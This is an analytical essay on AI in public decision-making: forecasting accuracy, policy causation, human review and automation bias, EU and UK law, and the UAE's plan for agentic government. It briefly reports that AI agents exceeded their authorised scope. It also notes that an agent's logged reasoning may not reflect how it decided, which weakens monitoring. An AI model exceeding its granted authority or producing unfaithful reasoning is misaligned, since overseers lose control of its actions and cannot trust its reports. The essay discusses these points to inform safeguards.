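Developers can also correct a system's calibration, for example by lowering its 70% forecasts if those events happen only 60% of the time. Some startups replay old questions using only information that existed at the time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A replay is a fair test only if the model did not learn the outcome in training, so unresolved questions provide better evidence.

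In the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the startup FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was close, and the three could agree because they share a mistake.

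### The Brier score

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a hosepipe ban this summer and a 30% chance to the water bill passing by December. The ban comes and the bill fails. The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Someone who answered 50% to both would score 0.25. A bolder forecaster who answered 95% and 60% would score about 0.18, because the mistake about the bill raises the score far more than the extra confidence about the ban lowers it.

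If the true probability of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by giving an honest probability. The second term is irreducible error, so any forecast of an event with a true probability of 30% has an expected score of at least 0.21. Much of the debate about the future of AI forecasting is about how much of the best human forecasters' error is irreducible.

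### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, the institute judged that several systems had probably caught up. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

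Half of the comparison uses questions generated from data series, such as share prices, where a machine has an advantage because it can look up past values. The other half uses questions from prediction platforms, including markets where people bet on events, and these more often require judgement about something new. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecast on these too, which no AI had done before.

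The human forecasts in this comparison are from 2024, though, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. To compare them with newer systems, it uses a statistical extrapolation that it admits becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they do better in teams that argue and revise. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is sound.

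It also objects that ForecastBench shows the systems current market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it was mostly copying them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None reliably beat the market price after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. This matters to a water authority because a system forecasting the region's water demand in 2045 would have no market price to copy.

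Metaculus' spring tournament is better evidence of independent skill, because it hid the human professionals' forecasts from the bots. A team of ten professionals faced a team of the best bots on 99 questions. The bots' average head-to-head score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance. A year earlier it was −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

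On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for about $2,000, so a government department could afford to build something similar. The human entrants may not have been the best in the world, and luck plays a large part in a single contest. Still, the Cup and the team result together make it hard to argue that skilled people are clearly ahead on such questions.

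The questions in the Cup run for up to four months, however, and a reservoir may take fifteen years to plan and build. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, perhaps because they rely on how often things happened in the past. If data centres come to use a lot of the region's water, that weakness will affect the forecast of water demand.

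### Whether there is room above the human level

These results can test a prediction from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think most of the remaining error is irreducible. In the Brier formula, this would mean that skilled people have already made (p − q)² small and that no one can reduce q(1 − q). They admit it is unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

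*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, calls the claim baseless and already on the way to being false. Its evidence is that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about a year behind superforecasters. That shows fast progress towards the human level, but the prediction is about performance above that level. Parity or a narrow win in one tournament would be compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. A large, repeated lead over teams of trained forecasters with their own software would refute their prediction, and no AI had one by late 2026.

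Alexander takes the prediction seriously and expects a clear answer within about two years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he gives a 70% chance that AI will become much better at forecasting than the best people. The blogger Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, expects it to become only slightly better. Reeves once helped compare prediction markets with very simple statistical models on sports results and film revenues, and found the markets barely more accurate. Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep matches unpredictable, for example with salary caps, and that geopolitics leaves more for a good forecaster to find.

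Even in Alexander's optimistic case, AI improves forecasts only modestly. He considers an event that will happen and that a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance. He roughly estimates that the best possible AI would, on average, give it a chance of between 54% and 62%. A gain like that would change the water authority's decision only if it moved the forecast across the threshold for building. If the authority would build at any drought risk above 30%, it would build at either 50% or 56%.

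Price and speed may matter more to governments than how accurate forecasts can become. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. The authority could forecast every assumption behind the reservoir, from interest rates to whether the water bill passes, and do so again each month. Governments have begun to buy such services. Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, suggests that using forecasts may be harder than making them accurate.

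### What a new policy would cause

An accurate drought forecast does not show whether a reservoir would help. Past data are often misleading about a policy's effect because governments do not choose policies at random. Suppose the authority has records for 200 districts, 100 with a reservoir and 100 without, and counts how many in each group had a water shortage last year.

| Districts with a shortage | Dry districts | Wet districts | All districts |
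|---|---|---|---|
| With a reservoir | 24 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 25 of 100 |
| Without a reservoir | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 100 |

Shortages are more common in districts with reservoirs (25%) than in those without (18%). Yet they are less common with a reservoir both among dry districts (30% against 50%) and among wet ones (5% against 10%). Reservoirs look harmful overall only because dry districts build most of them. The analyst can correct for dryness because the data include it. If well-run districts are also more likely to build reservoirs, and the data don't include how well each district was run, part of the apparent benefit may be due to good management.

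Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger neural network trained on it would solve this. A truly new policy also has no past examples to learn from. If water charges have never risen by more than 3% in a year, old bills cannot show how households would respond to a rise of 40%. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may no longer hold under another, because people change their behaviour in response.

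An AI forecaster's answer to an "if" question may not show what effect a policy would have. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. "If the region builds the reservoir, how likely are water restrictions in 2045?" is conditional. The probability may be high because regions tend to build reservoirs when they expect severe droughts, even if the reservoir would make restrictions less likely.

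AI systems may be weak even at conditional questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but still trailed the best human forecasters. One proposed way to get a causal answer is to forecast outcomes under many combinations of circumstances, then change only the policy. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many to ask of a person but which AI can handle easily. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method can work only if the variables include everything that influenced both the choice of policy and the outcome.

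The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to observe the effect that a forecaster should have predicted. A water authority can't replay its decisions. It can test a new tariff by introducing it in some randomly chosen districts before the others and comparing them, but it can't test a single large reservoir this way.

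Language models might help to decide which trials are worth running. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, and did no worse on unpublished studies, which it could not have memorised. GPT-4 therefore ranked the effects well, but it tended to exaggerate their size. That is a serious fault if the authority needs to know whether a tariff would save 3% of the region's water or 10%.

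Other researchers simulate whole populations. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model that played each person. The model matched participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations that give the model only a few facts about each person, such as age, race and party, are less trustworthy. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues found that ChatGPT reproduced average opinions fairly well but understated how much opinions vary. It also often misjudged how people's characteristics relate to their opinions, and its answers changed with the wording of the instructions and from one month to the next.

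These studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But nearly all of this evidence concerns what people answer in surveys. A household may tell an interviewer, real or simulated, that it would use less water if charges rose, and then use as much as before. For now, an authority can use simulated residents to find out whether a leaflet is confusing before printing it, but their answers are not a good reason to skip a real trial.

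### Finding options

The reservoir may be the wrong proposal. The region could instead repair leaking pipes, install meters, pay farmers to plant different crops, buy water from a neighbour or charge more in summer. A language model can produce this list in seconds and draft a first estimate for each item. This is a real improvement for an office with three planners and a consultant who specialises in reservoirs.

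But a list drawn from existing writing will favour well-known measures. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that training a statistical model to do well on average makes it worse in rare situations, and that the model may give no sign when it is in one. The best option for this region might be a disused quarry that two retired engineers remember. A planner could ask the model which local facts would change its recommendation, then ask people in the region about them.

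The way a question is framed limits the answers a system gives. If an official asks where to put a reservoir, even an excellent system may rank valleys without mentioning that fixing leaky pipes could make the reservoir unnecessary. Giving opponents of the scheme access to the same system would be an easy safeguard, because they have a strong motive to ask different questions.

### Disagreement about goals

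Suppose that the forecasting and the estimates go perfectly, and that everyone accepts the following figures.

| Option | Extra water per day | Cost | Families displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 100 million litres | £2.0 billion | 60 |
| Repairing leaks | 80 million litres | £1.5 billion | 0 |
| Desalination | 70 million litres | £1.8 billion | 0 |

If nothing else matters, analysis can eliminate desalination, because it costs more than repairing leaks and supplies less water, but it cannot determine which of the other two options to choose. Choosing the reservoir means accepting that another 20 million litres a day is worth £500 million and sixty homes. Two well-informed people can disagree about that without either making an error.

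Some researchers expect advanced AI to take over such choices. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) discuss automating discretionary government decisions with AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults. They write, as quoted in *AI as Social Technology*, that such systems could use objective factors and dispassionate reasoning "to carefully weigh trade-offs across alternative choices". They also warn that this automation could strengthen the state at the expense of liberty.

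*AI as Social Technology* answers that optimisation has no objective way to weigh aims that lack a common measure. It takes an example from a book that Herbert Simon wrote with two colleagues. In the 1930s, an American agency called the Works Progress Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. A system could have calculated how much of one aim the agency would lose by pursuing the other, but somebody would still have had to decide how much to give up. An official can ask a language model to balance such aims and will get a reasonable-sounding answer. The essay objects that there is no general way to measure whether that answer is right, and so no way to train the model to give better ones.

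Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, made a broader version of this argument in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called public policy problems "wicked", meaning stubborn rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as an equation or a chess position. A wicked problem has no definitive statement because people define it according to the solution they have in mind, so one person may say the region has too little water and another that it has too many golf courses. Planners never know when they have finished, and people judge the result as better or worse rather than true or false. Every attempt also has consequences that planners cannot undo. For example, they cannot give the families back their valley if demand turns out to be low.

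Developers cannot train a model on such problems as they do on mathematics, because a decision like the reservoir is made only once, its results take decades to appear, and there is no agreed way to score them. Better models could still do much of the work around the decision, because a wicked problem usually contains many tame ones. The amount of water leaking from the pipes, for example, can be measured, and a government that calls the whole subject wicked may be avoiding that measurement.

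The best reply to Rittel and Webber is that people often disagree about facts while believing that they disagree about values. If so, better analysis should bring them closer together. There is some evidence that AI can help with factual disagreements. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a GPT-4 model about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model answered their particular arguments. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

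However, agreement on facts does not always change what people want. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The muted consequences of correct information about immigration*, told Americans how many immigrants lived in the country. People who had overestimated the number revised their estimates, but their views on immigration policy hardly changed. Alexander is also pessimistic about politicians, who already adopt policies that almost no expert supports and could ignore an AI forecaster just as easily.

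AI may do more by helping people find a position they can share. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system to read the opinions of a small group and draft a statement that all its members might endorse. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The participants still decided what to endorse, so the system did not weigh their goals for them. They also had much less at stake than the families in the valley.

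In the reservoir dispute, a survey of the pipes might show that repairs would save only 30 million litres a day instead of 80 million. Some opponents of the reservoir would then change their minds, because they had been counting on the repairs. A farmer whose family has lived in the valley for two centuries might accept the new figure and still vote against the scheme.

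## Whether decision support remains support

People will probably keep the decision about the reservoir, since a minister who left it to software would have to explain to sixty families why their valley was flooded. A housing office that decides thousands of claims a month is less likely to keep people in charge of each decision. The claim that AI systems will advise while people decide depends on three premises: that human reviewers catch the systems' mistakes, that the law requires those reviewers, and that agencies have reasons of their own to keep them. Each premise is only partly true.

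### Whether people and AI do better together

The best evidence on reviewers comes from experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put 370 results on a common scale called Hedges' g, which is roughly

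g = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups and s is the typical spread of scores within a group.

On the measures used in the experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

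The average conceals large differences between tasks. The table compares the combination with the better of the person and the AI.

| Experiments | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
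| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results, so it could be due to chance, but the difference in results between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. In a housing office, writing to a tenant counts as a creative task, and choosing whether to stop her payment is a decision. The experiments therefore support giving officers a drafting assistant more than having them approve recommendations.

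It matters even more whether the person or the AI is better alone. In one set of experiments, people used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, review will help less as systems overtake officers, and the forecasts for 2030 imply that systems will do so on many more tasks.

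Newer models have not changed the pattern so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Hardly any of the studies had been in the first analysis.

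The newer analysis also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. In over 95% of its systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In a housing office, the system might assign each wage to the right month while the officer decides whether the lodger's cereal counts as a meal, with neither redoing the other's part. That dividing the work improves results is still a hypothesis, because the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways too. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage.

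These results are averages, mostly from experiments outside real workplaces, with participants ranging from doctors to students and online crowdworkers. They do not measure how often a reviewer catches the rare mistake that would make a family lose its home. An office might accept slightly lower average accuracy if review prevented such mistakes, but it would need evidence that it does.

### How good a reviewer has to be

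A simple calculation shows why review becomes harder to justify as a system improves. Let a be the share of recommendations that are right. Let c be the chance that the officer replaces a wrong recommendation with the right one, and w the chance that she replaces a right one with a wrong one. After her review, the share of correct decisions is

A = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

This is higher than a only if

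c/w > a/(1 − a).

If a system is right 73% of the time, the officer has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to overturn a right one, or her changes will make the decisions less accurate. The ratio rises to 9 when the system is right 90% of the time, and to 99 when it is right 99% of the time.

Suppose an officer corrects half of a system's wrong recommendations and wrongly changes one in twenty of the right ones. If she reviews 800 recommendations from a system that is 90% accurate, she corrects 40 errors and introduces 36, a net gain of only four correct recommendations. If the system is 99% accurate, she corrects 4 errors and introduces about 40, which lowers accuracy to below 95%. Her judgement is equally good in both cases, but the more accurate system leaves her far fewer errors to correct and more right recommendations to change by mistake.

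The calculation changes if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the office considers wrongly stopping a payment four times as bad as making an improper one, and she reviews only recommendations to stop. If 90% of these are right, her review reduces harm when c/w exceeds 0.9/(0.1 × 4) = 2.25, rather than 9. An office therefore has a better case for reviewing refusals and stopped payments than for reviewing everything. The test cases that a manager slips into her queue would also give estimates of c and w.

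### Automation bias among officials

People who work with an automated system often defer to it and check less for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer may miss an undeclared wage because the system raised no alert, or stop a payment on its advice although a payslip in the file contradicts it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews the evidence from public services. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was plainly wrong.

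American judges have the opposite tendency and depart from their risk tools too readily. In several jurisdictions they often overrode a tool's recommendation to release a defendant, so more people went to jail. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Both the judges and the police were bad at telling when to overrule their systems, and a training course that simply tells officers to trust the system less would not solve that problem.

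Other evidence is more favourable to officials. Green cites an evaluation of the Allegheny child welfare tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more inclined to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this tendency, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently made them wary.

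These were judgements about a hypothetical case, so they are limited evidence of how an officer would decide when she has already reviewed seventy-nine recommendations and wants to go home. They do suggest that automation bias is not inevitable. Caseload, training and what happens to staff who disagree may matter as much as the software.

Green reviews the evidence and reaches a harsher conclusion, that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. He thinks the requirement reassures the public about a system that should not be in use, and lets the agency and its supplier blame a frontline officer when something goes wrong. Before an agency could use a system, he would make it justify the system in writing, with evidence that the planned form of review works, and obtain democratic approval. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the system to inform decisions at all.

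That may be too much to ask where current practice is poor. In both analyses by Vaccaro and her co-authors, people with AI did better on average than people without it, so a system can improve an officer's decisions even if she is bad at catching its mistakes. That is a reason to use the system, but it does not make her a reliable safeguard against those mistakes, and agencies often confuse the two.

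### What the law requires

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word precisely. Canada's rule for its federal agencies, one of the stricter ones, requires a person to make the final decision if its likely impact is high or very high.

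The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a tenant's benefit clearly has such effects. But Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore automate benefit decisions by passing a law that includes such safeguards. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, allows fully automated decisions where legislation permits them and the rules leave no discretion or room for judgement.

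An office could also try to get around the word "solely" by adding an officer who approves everything. In guidance that Green quotes, the British data protection regulator says that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". It is harder to say how much an officer has to do before her involvement counts.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed part of this question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the woman might have been unable to get an explanation of the decision,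 because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply if a contractor sold risk scores to a benefits office and officers nearly always stopped payments when the score was high. If it did, the contractor could not avoid Article 22 by pointing to the officers' signatures. But the ruling concerned a private contract, and courts still have to work out how heavily an official must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

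The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, are classed as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret, disregard and override the output and stay aware of automation bias. An office that uses one must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require an officer to consider every claim before a payment stops. It requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm each result.

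These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. If that date stands, some European offices could reach 2030 before the oversight duty applies to the software they rely on.

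Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general restriction on automation now covers only significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make their case, reach a human, and contest the result. A tenant whose award depends on her rent and wages therefore has less protection from automation than one whose award depends on a disability.

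In another respect, the British law is stricter than the old wording. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so approving decisions without reading them should not count as involvement. But ministers can specify by regulation what does count, and a future government might choose a broad definition.

The law therefore supports the second premise much less than it first appears to. It often guarantees the tenant access to a person only after the decision, so a system can act before anyone has read her file. Legislatures can also change the law, as the European postponement and the British reform show.

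### Tools under pressure to become agents

If the law leaves agencies a choice, they will largely follow their own interests. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described an attractive division of labour between people and AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He distinguished an agent, which works out which action would best achieve a goal and carries it out, from a tool, which does the same calculation but only displays the result. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds a route the driver is free to ignore. Most software works like this, and Karnofsky saw no reason why very capable AI could not.

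Eric Drexler developed a related idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that AI can become extremely capable as a collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. In a housing office, one service might extract the facts, another propose ways to handle an overpayment, and a third look for flaws in the proposals. Officials would choose among the proposals, and no system would need goals that extended beyond its task.

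Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks such arrangements are unstable. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argues that a person who must approve each step is slow and expensive, so organisations that remove her will outperform those that don't. He also argues that agents become more capable than tools because they can choose what to look up, what to try next and when to stop calculating.

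The second argument has held up well. An agent that can query the rent register and ask the tenant for a missing page will resolve claims that a system limited to a fixed file cannot. But an office can let an agent investigate this way and still have an officer decide the award. Only the economic argument is a reason to remove the officer from that decision.

That argument applies less directly to government, because tenants cannot take their claims to a faster competitor. But agencies do have queues and budgets, and the GDPval estimates imply that once a model is good enough, most of the remaining saving comes from reviewing less of its work. Agencies can also fail to act on good advice. Bullock and colleagues describe a fraud system that correctly identified fictitious firms, as inspections confirmed, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process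 for acting on the warnings. A manager in that department might well ask why the system could not suspend the registrations itself.

A tool can also become an agent in small steps. Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot from India's agriculture ministry, answers more than 8,000 questions a day from farmers about government schemes. Kannan K, in *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously*, points out that an agentic component could let such a service do more than provide information. A farmer who learns that he qualifies for a payment would naturally want the chatbot to apply for it. The next step would be for an agent to verify his documents, which is part of an official's work.

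Agencies also have a reason to keep people involved that has little to do with the quality of decisions. When something goes wrong, a department can say that an officer approved it. Agencies could therefore keep requiring human signatures for a long time, even where nobody considers the cases. The third premise would then be formally true without benefiting the tenant.

In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), a working group of officials from several governments writes that AI is moving from tools that support decisions to systems that act, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step. The group believes that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep such systems safe and trustworthy. These are its members' views, not an official OECD position.

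IT-Online reports that Gartner, a technology consultancy, predicts at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. Gartner also predicts that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explanations and human involvement for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. The first prediction would be easy to meet if one agent in one ministry counted. The second could come true even if officers approve everything. Gartner surveyed 138 people in government organisations, but the published answers cover priorities and obstacles such as old software, so they give little support to either date.

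### Half of a government in two years

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious government plan to delegate decisions to AI. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that 50% of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Ministers and heads of agencies will be assessed partly on how fast they adopt the new system, which gives them a strong reason to remove any step that slows a service down, including steps carried out by people.

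The first four agents, which the government launched in May, were more modest than the announcement. Most of them provide decision support, although they are called agents. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the procurement agent supports purchasing teams, the tax auditing agent improves data checking, and the customer service agent finds information for staff. Only the technical support agent, which "manages IT services", sounds as though it does much on its own.

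The official language has also softened. In August, Huda Al Hashimi, a federal official, summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The strategy the cabinet approved in November describes models "supported by" agentic AI across half of government operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An agency could meet that target by giving its staff agents while people still make every decision. But the strategy also aims to cut the time operations take by at least half, which would be difficult if an officer still had to read everything.

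Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, explained in October how the government arrived at its 50% target. Officials reviewed all government services and found that about 70% were suitable for some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. If the target applied to services alone, the government would have to convert about five in every seven of those it considers suitable.

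Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that Al Olama also ruled out letting agents make any decision that could affect a person's livelihood, "especially at this point", because the government does not yet know what the technology can do. He gave passport renewal as an example of a suitable task. Under that rule, an agent could renew the passport of the tenant in the housing example but could not stop her rent payment. The phrase "at this point" leaves room to change the rule once the government thinks it knows more.

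Some services run by individual emirates already go beyond support. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform automatically renews certain licences without an application, and in July Ajman announced that an AI agent had completed a trade licence renewal, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). A trade licence affects a shopkeeper's livelihood, but the federal rule may not cover TAMM because the platform belongs to the emirate. Renewing a licence is also much less dangerous than refusing one, since a wrong refusal may close the shop, whereas the government may be able to correct a wrong renewal by withdrawing the licence later.

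Because of that difference, a benefits office could compromise by letting an agent approve straightforward claims at once and send every possible refusal, reduction or stopped payment to an officer. Most tenants would get their money sooner, and nobody would lose money unless a person had considered the case. The office would pay some improper claims, but it could estimate how many by checking a random sample. It would also have to guard against automation bias, since every file that reached an officer would already be flagged as a possible problem.

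The UAE's experience may not transfer easily. Al Olama called the model unique and said it would not apply directly to the United States, China or India, although parts of it could be scaled. The programme is also too new to show how often its agents make mistakes. But it is evidence that a government can decide to hand routine transactions to AI agents without waiting for a system that matches people at every task.

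### Keeping an agent within its authority

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their own agents had exceeded their authorised scope, so an agency that delegates work to an agent cannot rely on instructions alone to keep the agent within its powers. An agent with the wrong permissions could alter thousands of awards in a morning. An official can exceed her powers too, but she usually knows that she could lose her job, and she can handle only so many files in a day.

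The safer method is to build the limits into the systems around the agent. If the payment software requires an officer's electronic approval to reduce an award, the agent cannot reduce one alone, however it interprets its task. Al Olama compares this to banks, where larger transactions need higher authority and one person checks what another has prepared. The arrangement fails if the agent can obtain the officer's login or if the officer approves reductions without reviewing them.

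The technical means to check what an AI agent may do on behalf of a person or company are incomplete. In November 2026 the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rated how well existing public systems can do this. Her ratings appear in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*.

| What a service needs to check | Her rating |
|---|---|
| Who approved the action | Strong |
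| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial |
| Whether someone may represent a company | Weak |
| Whether this action is within the agent's authority | To be built |

Eichholtzer wrote about agents that represent citizens and companies, and benefits offices will have to deal with those too. A tenant might have an agent report her new wage, and the office would need to know whether she had authorised it to do that and whether it could also accept a repayment plan. Eichholtzer recommends recording who granted the authority, which acts it permits, how long it lasts and whether the agent may pass it on. Agents should have their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login. A benefits office could apply the same rules to the agents it runs itself.

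The UAE also requires every federal AI agent to connect to what Al Olama calls a control tower, which records the agent's actions and its "thoughts", meaning the reasoning it writes out as it works. People and other AI systems audit these records continuously. Auditors can use the action log to find every payment that an agent changed. The written reasoning is weaker evidence because it may not match how the agent reached its result. AI auditors that resemble the agents may also miss the same mistakes.

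This moves human oversight from single cases to the system as a whole. As Green recommends, the institution takes responsibility for showing that the system works. But he would also require the public to see the evidence and approve the system before anyone used it, which an internal control tower does not provide.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

Al Olama says the institution that deployed an agent is responsible for any harm to a citizen. This is better than blaming the agent, which cannot pay compensation or lose office, or a junior officer who had no time to read the file. But it does not by itself get the tenant her money back. She still has to know that the decision was wrong, find someone who can change it and persuade them, possibly while falling behind on her rent.

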